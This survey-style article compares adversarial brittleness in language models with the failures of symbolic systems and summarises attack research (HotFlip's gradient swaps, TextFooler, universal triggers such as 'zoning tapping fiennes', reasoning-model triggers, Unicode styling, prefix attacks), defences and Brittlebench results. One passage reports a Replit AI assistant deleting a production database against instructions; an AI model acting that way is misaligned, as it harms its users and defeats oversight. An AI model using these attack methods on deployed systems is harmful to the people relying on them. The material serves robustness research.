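# Adversarial brittleness in language models and how it differs from failures of symbolic systems

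## What brittleness means for language models and for symbolic systems

Brittleness in artificial intelligence is a tendency to fail when an input differs slightly from those a system handles well. Researchers apply the term to two very different kinds of program, language models and symbolic systems. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and most models in public use are further trained to answer questions. A symbolic system, such as an expert system, logic solver or proof checker, reasons by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. A misspelling that a human reader would hardly notice can change a language model's answer. A symbolic system may have no entry for the misspelt word, or may never receive it because someone has already translated the sentence into a formula.

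### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model might be given the premises "All dogs bark" and "Rex is a dog" and asked whether Rex barks. The text must first be split into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Many models use a version of byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. A common word such as "dog" usually becomes one token, while a misspelling such as "dgo" is usually split into several.

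Each token then becomes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes these vectors as points in a space of many dimensions, where words of similar meaning lie close together, so "hound" starts out near "dog". The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of earlier tokens. The network then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Wollowski's *Transformers* (2024) gives the example of "Thanks for all the", where the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "fish". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write out reasoning steps this way, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

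A language model has no separate component that checks whether the answer follows from the premises. It answers "Yes" when "Yes" is more probable than "No", and any edit to the text changes those probabilities, usually without changing the answer. A typo that lowers the probability of "Yes" by 0.05 doesn't change the answer if "Yes" started at 0.98, but it can if "Yes" started at 0.52 and "No" at 0.48.

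### Knowledge bases, inference engines and two properties of deduction

A classic symbolic system has two parts. The knowledge base holds facts ("Rex is a dog") and rules ("if x is a dog, then x barks"). The inference engine is a general-purpose program that applies the rules to the facts. In forward chaining, it finds the rules whose conditions match stored facts, chooses one to apply, and stores the result. It repeats this until no rule yields anything new. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal, "Rex barks", finds a rule that concludes that something barks, and then looks for the fact that Rex is a dog. Both methods require the symbol in the fact to match the symbol in the rule exactly.

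A logic solver works on formulas. Here they are ∀x (Dog(x) → Barks(x)), which means "for every x, if x is a dog then x barks", and Dog(rex), which means "Rex is a dog". A common way to prove that Rex barks is to add the opposite, "Rex does not bark", and search for an interpretation that makes all three statements true. None exists, so it follows that Rex barks.

Classical deduction has two properties that matter for robustness. The first is that consistently renaming things doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. If all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks, and the argument remains valid when "blicket", a word not otherwise in use, replaces every "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every interpretation of its nonlogical words that makes its premises true. These interpretations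 can vary the meanings of "dog" and "Rex", but not of "all" and "if".

The other property is monotony: adding premises never removes a valid conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes this as robustness under added information. It holds even when a new premise contradicts the others. If "Rex does not bark" is added to premises that imply "Rex barks", classical logic still yields "Rex barks", along with every other statement. This is one reason engineers often want something less rigid.

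Many practical rule bases are non-monotonic, meaning that new information can make them withdraw a conclusion. A program may contain the rule that a bird flies unless the program can prove it is a penguin. If the program knows only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies, but it withdraws that conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. The program treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it, which programmers call negation as failure. The related closed-world assumption is that the stored information is complete. The encyclopedia's example is a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and tells the client that there is none.

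### One question, three small edits

Some edits to the Rex problem leave its answer unchanged, at least for an ordinary reader. An edit might introduce a typo into the second premise ("Rex is a dgo") or replace "dog" with a near-synonym ("Rex is a hound"). It might also add a distractor, a sentence with no bearing on the answer, such as "The cat next door never makes a sound." Suppose three systems receive the edited problems: a language model, a small rule base with no entry for "hound", and a solver that receives its formulas from a careful human translator.

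With the typo, the language model gets different tokens. It will probably still answer yes, since its training text contained plenty of misspellings, but no property of the procedure guarantees it. In the rule base "dgo" matches no symbol, so the engine never obtains the fact it needs. What the user then sees depends on the design: an error message, "unknown", or, under the closed-world assumption, a flat and wrong "no". The solver is safe because the translator reads past the typo and writes Dog(rex) as before. A careless translator who wrote Dgo(rex) would undo this. The solver would treat Dgo and Dog as unrelated predicates and return, correctly for those formulas, that the conclusion does not follow. (Had the same typo run through both premises, the renaming property would have rescued the argument.)

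"Hound" causes a deeper difficulty, because nothing in the form of the sentences shows that hounds are dogs. Logicians distinguish formal consequence, which depends on structure alone, from material consequence, which also depends on what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second kind with "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin". The step from hound to dog is also material, so a correct formalisation needs a further premise, ∀x (Hound(x) → Dog(x)). The solver can complete the proof only with that premise, so a rule base without it fails on every hound for the same reason until someone adds the rule. The language model has an advantage because the two words' vectors start out close together. It could still answer wrongly, because text about hounds often describes them baying or howling, and that association might draw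 some probability away from "yes".

The irrelevant sentence about a cat that never makes a sound is a problem mainly for the language model. The model mixes information from the sentence's tokens into every later vector, so "never makes a sound" could push the answer towards "no". The rule base stores a useless fact or skips the sentence, unless its input routine rejects any text that contains an unknown word. The solver's logic is monotonic, so the old proof remains valid after the sentence is added. But monotonicity doesn't limit how long the solver needs to find that proof, and real solvers sometimes run out of time after edits that change nothing logically.

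### Average-case and worst-case robustness

One edited sentence is not enough to measure robustness, so let S(x) be the set of all variants of a question x that preserve its meaning, including x itself. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a variant if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information that the question needs. They checked samples with a language model as judge and, for the riskiest edits, with three expert annotators. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

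Write c(x′) = 1 if the system answers variant x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. Two accuracies follow:

- Average-case accuracy is the mean of c(x′) over all variants in S(x), averaged over all questions.
- Worst-case accuracy is the minimum of c(x′) over S(x), averaged over all questions. A question counts only if the system answers every variant correctly.

A system that answers 100 questions in 20 wordings each and gets 1,900 of the 2,000 answers right has an average-case accuracy of 95%. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording, depends on how the 100 errors are distributed. Worst-case accuracy is also 95% if the system misses five questions in all 20 wordings, but it is zero if the system answers exactly one wording of each question incorrectly. If every answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the expected worst-case accuracy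 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

In that last case, a model that samples its answers at random could score 36% without any sensitivity to wording, because each of the 20 tries is another chance to fail. A study that runs each wording only once cannot distinguish this random variation from sensitivity to wording.

Real models also show this gap. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, gave seven models eleven fluent wordings of each query and had a GPT-4 model estimate how often each answer would beat a reference answer. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, had an average win rate of 29.18% and a worst-wording rate of 9.38%. Part of such a gap would appear even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores falls below their average. Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude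 Opus 4.5. They split the variance in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. They define brittleness as the second part's share of the total. In the imaginary test above, that share is 0% when the errors fall on five questions the model gets wrong in every wording and 100% when each question has one bad wording, although average accuracy is 95% in both cases. In the real models, it reached about half. Because the team ran each condition only once, they treat this figure as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

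*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), a paper on image classifiers, proposes a compromise between average-case and worst-case standards. It counts an input as a failure only if the share of harmful perturbations exceeds a tolerance ρ. If one in 20 wordings of every question causes an error, all the questions pass at a tolerance of 5% and fail at 1%. The paper argues that a strict worst-case standard overcompensates for rare events. That seems fair for accidental typos, but the compromise is less reassuring when someone is deliberately searching for the rare failures.

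### Two senses of "brittle"

The older sense of "brittle" comes from expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. Such a system is brittle if it fails in situations its builders didn't foresee. For a language model, "brittle" means that small changes to the input alter its answers, often on questions it otherwise handles well.

A single edit can expose both kinds of weakness, so the pattern of failures distinguishes them better than the size of the edit. Anyone can read the rule base's vocabulary and list in advance the words that will defeat it. Cao and colleagues looked for something comparable in language models and found very little. Within the Llama family, only 2% of worst wordings were the worst for every member, and across all seven models the overlap was close to zero. They also could not predict a model's bad wordings from its internal states or from how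 probable the model rated the text. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) has since made partial progress. It links the worst paraphrases to a drift in the distance between the vectors that represent the texts, and uses this link to train models against such paraphrases. The training raised worst-case win rates by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, a modest gain compared with the gaps that Cao and colleagues measured.

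Predictable failure has a practical value that accuracy scores don't capture. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific, known tasks from one that fails at random equally often. (An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools.) They measure consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. By this measure, the rule base without "hound" is perfectly consistent even though it always fails on hounds.

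### What each kind of study can establish

An automated search looks through S(x) for a variant that makes the system fail. One success proves that worst-case robustness is imperfect, and a high success rate sets a low upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because S(x) is usually too large to search completely and a better search might find a failure. The search also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would happen to enter the same inputs.

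Controlled tests come closer to that. The experimenter fixes the perturbations beforehand, applies them to a whole set of questions and compares the scores with those on the originals. If only the wording has changed, and there are enough questions or repeated runs to average out chance, the wording caused the difference. But the summary figure is easy to misread. Romanou and colleagues report the drop from the clean benchmark to the type of perturbation that lowers the overall score most. This is a much milder test than choosing the most harmful variant for each question. Suppose the 20 wordings in the imaginary test are the original and 19 types of perturbation, and the system fails a different five of the 100 questions under each. Every wording then scores 95% and the drop is zero, even though the system fails every question under one of the wordings. Rabanser and colleagues' prompt-robustness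 score, which divides accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original prompts, would be a perfect 1. Their study excludes adversarial attacks.

Case reports describe failures in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues cite one in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Such a report shows that the failure can happen outside a laboratory, and a good one also traces the cause. Case reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the uses without failures and people are more likely to write up spectacular failures. Much of the evidence on expert systems consists of case reports, so it is hard to compare with a percentage from a benchmark.

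Only a trial that gives both systems the same questions and the same perturbations can directly support the claim that one is more robust than the other. Even then, the result applies only to the versions, tasks and perturbations tested, and it depends heavily on the form of the input. If experimenters give a symbolic solver correct formulas and a language model raw English, the solver's score includes the work of whoever wrote the formulas. A fair comparison gives both systems the same English sentences, including any typos.

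## Attacks on language models found by automated search

An automated attack starts from an input that a model handles correctly, changes it, and keeps the changes that push the model towards a wrong answer. It stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the attack reaches a limit on attempts. Researchers first attacked image classifiers this way, and later text models. The early text models they attacked were mostly small neural networks trained for one task, such as sorting news articles by topic, so the old success rates are a poor guide to current language models. The methods still apply to current models, though, and they still raise doubts about whether the altered text has the same correct answer as the original.

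### From altered images to added sentences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x, they looked for the smallest change r that made a network assign x + r to a wrong label of their choice. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they used an approximate numerical method, which found a barely visible r for every image they tried on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (brightness runs from 0 to 1) reduced a small two-layer network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused it no errors. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial images lie in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Image classifiers still have this problem, according to the title of *Most Convolutional Networks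 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Text is harder than images to attack with small changes. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can change a word only by replacing it with another, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoided this problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding a sentence at the end. The paper used SQuAD, a Stanford dataset in which a system answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph.

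Their main method, AddSent, begins by altering the question. "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" becomes "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?" The program then combines the altered question with a false answer of the right type to make a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." Crowd workers correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the true answer. The program tests the remaining sentences, at most five, and keeps the one that lowers the model's score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A cruder method, AddAny, strings together ten words without regard for grammar, testing replacements at each position and keeping whichever lowers the expected score most. It reduced the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

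Human readers' scores also fell under AddSent, from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from taking the worst result over several sentences, which also counts ordinary mistakes. With a single approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, while one of the stronger models fell from 80.0 on the original paragraphs to 46.9.

The reading models failed in the opposite way to the image classifiers. An image classifier treats two pictures of the same thing as different, whereas the reading models treated a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. Jia and Liang call the first error oversensitivity and the second overstability. Fixing one could worsen the other, since a model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore the ones that matter.

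### HotFlip's estimate

AddAny can run the model thousands of times for one question. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a much cheaper way to choose edits when the attacker has full access to the network. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability, and on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each coordinate of a token's vector increased. The procedure is:

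1. Run the model once on the text and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, which yields the gradient g at every token's vector.
3. For each token, with vector a, and each possible replacement, with vector b, estimate the change in loss as (b − a) · g.
4. Make the swap with the largest estimate, then recompute the gradients before choosing another.

The formula multiplies the distance moved along each coordinate by the slope along it and adds up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it for vectors that have a 1 in the token's own slot and 0 everywhere else, but it gives the same result for ordinary token vectors.

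Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "a good film" as positive, with a probability of 80%. The vector for "good" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss at that point is (−2, 1). An attacker can replace "good" with "fine", at (0.8, 0.7), or "decent", at (0.9, 0.1). Switching to "fine" changes the vector by (−0.2, 0.2), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.2 × −2) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.6. Switching to "decent" changes it by (−0.1, −0.4), which gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The attacker picks "fine" because it raises the estimated loss. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a rise of 0.6 would cut that probability from 80% to about 44%, and the classifier would label the review negative. "Decent" would raise the probability to about 98%.

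A 20-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allow about a million single-word swaps. Testing them all exactly takes about a million runs of the model, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate their effects with one forward pass, one backward pass and some quick arithmetic. The estimate is inexact because the gradient describes the slope at the original word, and a swap jumps to a different point. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps several of the best partial sets of edits at each step.

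Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto changed its label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. When up to a tenth of the characters could be changed, the attack succeeded on 98.16% of articles. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original text to 85.71% on the altered text. The researchers also attacked a film-review classifier by replacing whole words, allowing only close synonyms with the same part of speech. One or two replacements made it misclassify only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had originally got right.

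### Triggers for any input, and searches without gradients

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the same estimate to a batch of texts at once. They began with a filler phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaced its words to raise the average probability of a chosen wrong label. For film reviews, this produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% when placed in front of them.

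Automated search also found an attack on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut three models' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where the second sentence had followed from the first. A human might also hesitate over a sentence that begins with "nobody", so some of the drop may reflect a reasonable reading of the altered sentence. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics can detect gibberish attack phrases, and tries to find natural-sounding ones instead.

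Someone attacking a commercial model usually sees only its outputs and can't compute gradients. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the probability of each label. The program ranks the words in a sentence by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of vectors designed for finding synonyms. It rejects those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's overall vector too much, then runs the model on the sentence with each remaining candidate. If a candidate changes the model's answer, the attack ends. Otherwise the program keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves to the next word.

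Jin and colleagues took BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, trained it further for each task, and then attacked it. On film reviews, the attack changed about one word in six and reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It took an average of 166 runs of the model for a 20-word review. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

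### Did the edits keep the meaning?

Such figures measure robustness only if a reader would still give the altered text its original label. Jin and colleagues had two judges label 100 altered texts per task, and the labels matched those of the originals for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. They also listed errors their program made. In one, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. In another, it replaced "kid" with "girl", which is harmless in a film review but changes the correct answer when the task is to decide whether a sentence about a kid implies the altered sentence.

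Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Earlier studies had often asked whether two texts were similar, a less precise question because readers may say yes to any pair that differs by a few words. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4, and TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28. In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, which is arguably correct.

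TextFooler and an older attack introduced grammatical errors in 38% of their edits. When Morris and colleagues tightened the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over the older attack came from looser rules about what counts as a synonym, and that the older attack's search method did better when both used the same rules. Some real failures remained under the stricter rules. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the review as positive.

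TextFooler fared better in the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. People labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals, and recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Labelling accuracy was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly below that for the originals, but only 55.4%, barely above chance, for two attacks that draw their replacement words from a language model. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also rated TextFooler the best overall of the attacks it compared.

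These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because a review can lose part of its meaning and still be plainly hostile. An edit may therefore fail Morris and colleagues' test and pass Dyrmishi and colleagues'. Small changes in meaning matter more in tasks that depend on exact wording. In *AdvExpander* (2020), people judged whether two questions had the same meaning, and their accuracy on TextFooler's versions fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". The near-total collapses in accuracy reported in 2019 therefore overstate how brittle the models were, by an amount that varies with the task.

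### Searches against models that reason

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that could be added to the end of any mathematics problem to make a model err. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed a sentence, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 tried the altered problem, and a third language model checked the answer. If V3 still answered correctly, GPT-4o revised the sentence, up to 20 times. V3 was a less expensive substitute for the intended target, DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

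The search found a failure for 574 (35%) of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved in their original form. A model that erred at random on 2% of runs would fail at least once in 20 tries on a third of problems, so chance may explain much of this. Of the 574 altered problems, 114 also made R1 fail. The team checked these by hand and found that about 60% still meant the same as the original. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 valid adversarial examples.

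The team extracted three all-purpose triggers from these: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On a sample of 225 problems, R1's error rate was 1.50% without a trigger and 4.50% with the triggers, counting a problem as a failure if any of the three caused an error.

That tripling needs a discount for the two extra tries. If 1.50% is the chance of an error on a single run, and the runs are independent, three runs with no trigger at all would contain an error 4.4% of the time. The same sum for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, gives 8.2%, and Rajeev and colleagues measured 8.00%. (If the errors cluster on a few hard problems, chance explains less.)

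The results for single triggers are better evidence. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The cat sentence left R1's error rate unchanged and multiplied the smaller model's by 1.24, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175, the most effective trigger, is a false hint rather than an irrelevant remark. On one triangle problem, R1's written solution reached a length of 94, ran into contradictions, and then gave 175 because the problem suggested it.

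Changing the look of the letters can do far more damage. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes decorative alphabets that people use on social media. Readers see the same word with the same meaning, but the model gets different tokens. *TinyAttack* (Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu, 2026) rewrote text in five such styles. Performance dropped by 29–92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6–88.5% on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. Converting decorative letters back to plain ones before the model receives them would presumably prevent many of these failures, so they are better evidence about how models read text than about how they reason.

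*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on models that compute a short series of hidden vectors, typically about ten, before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning. For each problem, the attack searched for a few tokens to put in front of it. It used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then ran the model on a sample of them. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the attack, using five-token prefixes, on three sets of arithmetic word problems. CODI and PCCoT reason in hidden vectors, while the other two models write their reasoning as text.

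| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (text) | 40.67 → 25.33 | 58.00 → 37.00 | 61.00 → 42.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (text) | 77.33 → 61.44 | 80.00 → 65.00 | 98.00 → 95.00 |
| CODI (hidden vectors) | 56.00 → 3.89 | 61.00 → 2.00 | 98.00 → 7.00 |
| PCCoT (hidden vectors) | 48.33 → 1.11 | 49.00 → 0.67 | 95.00 → 3.67 |

Number tokens caused much of the harm. About 70% of the prefixes found for CODI contained them, against 1% of those for Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred number tokens from the search, CODI scored 26.00% on GSM8K, compared with 7.78% when the search was unrestricted. A stray number before an arithmetic problem would hardly reduce a careful person's accuracy to 4%, though it might make them hesitate. All these models are very small by the standards of 2026, and the attacker had full access to them.

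Searches can also find inputs that get a model to disregard its safety training.

### What defences have bought

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It lowered the attack's success rate against Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier from 98.16% to 69.32% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated the adversarial training examples with a quick version of the search, and they attribute the remaining failures mainly to the stronger version they used for testing.

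The gains against TextFooler were small. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output lowered a model's accuracy, while training on the output of their stricter version did not. This would be expected if some of TextFooler's edits had made the old labels wrong. *Same Question, Different Words*, a more recent paper, also reports only modest gains from training against harmful paraphrases.

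Evidence on whether larger models resist attacks better is indirect, because the models compared also differ in other ways. Under TextFooler, BERT still classified 11.5% of film reviews correctly, while an older and much smaller recurrent network managed 3.1%. R1 made fewer errors than its smaller offshoot with the three mathematics triggers, but it also made fewer without them. Mamta and colleagues report a range for Gemini and GPT that starts lower than the range for open models but ends almost as high. Larger models make fewer errors before an attack, but it isn't clear that they lose a smaller share of their correct answers under one.

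The main evidence for more reasoning time is Chen and colleagues' comparison of CODI, which is built on Llama-3.2-1B, with Llama using written reasoning. Under attack on GSM8K, CODI kept 7% of its original accuracy and Llama kept 62%. They suggest that a longer written chain gives a model the chance to correct an early mistake. CODI was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

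Attacks can also work by corrupting a model's written reasoning. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in text, clean problems together with the reasoning it had produced under attack, and its accuracy fell from 70.67% to 35.33%. When they gave it the attacked problems with its clean reasoning, its accuracy was 70.33%, so almost all of the harm from the adversarial prefix came through the corrupted reasoning.

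Triggers can also lengthen a model's reasoning, which uses more compute even when the answer is still correct. In Rajeev and colleagues' tests, responses grew to more than twice their original length in 16.2% of cases for R1, 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs.

### Transfer between models, and frequency in use

An attacker can search for an attack on a model they own and then try it on one they don't, so it matters whether attacks transfer between models. Transfer rates vary widely. Among Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers, images built to defeat one network defeated another between 2% and 87% of the time. One of Wallace and colleagues' triggers produced a chosen false answer to 31.6% of "why" questions on the model they searched and 49.7% on a model they hadn't. Chen and colleagues altered images to defeat a model called SkiLa.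 The altered images reduced the score of another model, Monet, to zero on one benchmark but left it at 97.37% on another.

TextFooler's results suggest that some attacks may only seem to transfer between models because the edits changed the correct answer. BERT scored 90.2% on film reviews altered to defeat a convolutional network, almost the same as on unaltered reviews. On sentence pairs, the same kind of test cut its accuracy from 89.4% to 67.7%. But changing one noun in a sentence pair can change the correct answer. Every competent model will then give the new answer and be marked wrong, so the attack will seem to transfer perfectly. About 40% of the altered problems that also defeated R1 had changed in meaning.

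Inputs found by search are far more harmful than typical ones. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms chosen to cause errors, and it reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues had it pick which words to replace at random, accuracy was 68.3%. Inputs found by search are also unlikely to appear by accident. Users don't accidentally type the trigger phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" before a film review, for example. Decorative letters are an exception, since people already post them. The number of users who encounter a trigger that works on any input depends on how widely someone spreads it.

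## Tests with typos, formatting changes and rewording

Controlled tests use perturbations chosen in advance instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so their results reflect what ordinary users experience better than an attack's success rate does. How closely they reflect it depends on whether the perturbations resemble what people type.

### Prompt formats and the 76-point gap

Anyone who writes a prompt makes choices that don't affect its meaning, such as whether to put a colon or a dash after "Question" and how many spaces to leave. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread to measure how much these choices affect performance. As *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes it, the method varies separators, letter case and spacing, and reports the spread in performance. On one classification task, the spread for Meta's Llama-2-13B was 76 percentage points.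 *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites that gap as a reason to distrust single accuracy scores. However, this is an extreme result from a single task, and a typical format change lowers performance much less.

In 2024, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues reworded whole instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using more than 6.5 million instances. Their paper, *State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation*, reports that the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

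Those models are old, and larger models with more training might not have the same problem. Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Brittlebench partly to test this.

### Brittlebench's four families of perturbations

Brittlebench takes existing benchmarks and alters their questions. The October 2026 version uses eight. Six are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. The others are HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The team ran more than 1,800 evaluations, mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The perturbations belong to four families:

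- Word-level changes are typos, merged or split words, extra spaces, and dropped stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of").
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary or the sentence structure, or rewords the question freely. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases.

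By default, the software gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question contains about ten. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* cites evidence that roughly 14% of health searches contain any typos at all. Brittlebench's typo scores therefore measure accuracy on badly garbled text. Romanou and colleagues found that the accuracy of two large open models fell fairly steadily as the number of typos rose, so a user who makes one typo should expect a much smaller loss.

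The check on whether the altered questions kept their meaning also leaves some doubt. A language model acting as judge passed 99.8% of them. The check covered the four riskiest edits (typos, dropped stopwords, merged words and split words), which can destroy information by breaking up a phrase such as "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. But the judge agreed with the human annotators on only 94% of examples. Since it hardly ever reported damage, most of these disagreements were presumably over questions that a person considered damaged and the judge passed. Part of the loss from typos and dropped words may therefore come from questions that had become hard for anyone to answer.

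### Which changes cost the most

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful type of change in each family. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
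| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, whether the model was large or small. Claude's largest loss came from runs of extra spaces scattered through the text, while typos lowered its score by 4.28 points. GPT-5's largest loss came from typos, though its scores probably understate what it can do because it ran with minimal reasoning. Resampling the six benchmarks gave 95% intervals for the word-level loss of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, which are too wide to establish which of the two is more robust. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

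The effect of padding varied much more between models. Quotation marks around the text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.61 points and GPT-5's by only 0.77, while Claude scored slightly higher with extra spaces or line breaks than without them. Some of Llama's drop probably came from failing to answer in the required form. When the prompt included worked examples, quotation marks reduced its score from 33.13% to 10.67%, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring software counts an answer only if it appears inside a specified tag, so a model that picks the right option but omits the tag gets no credit.

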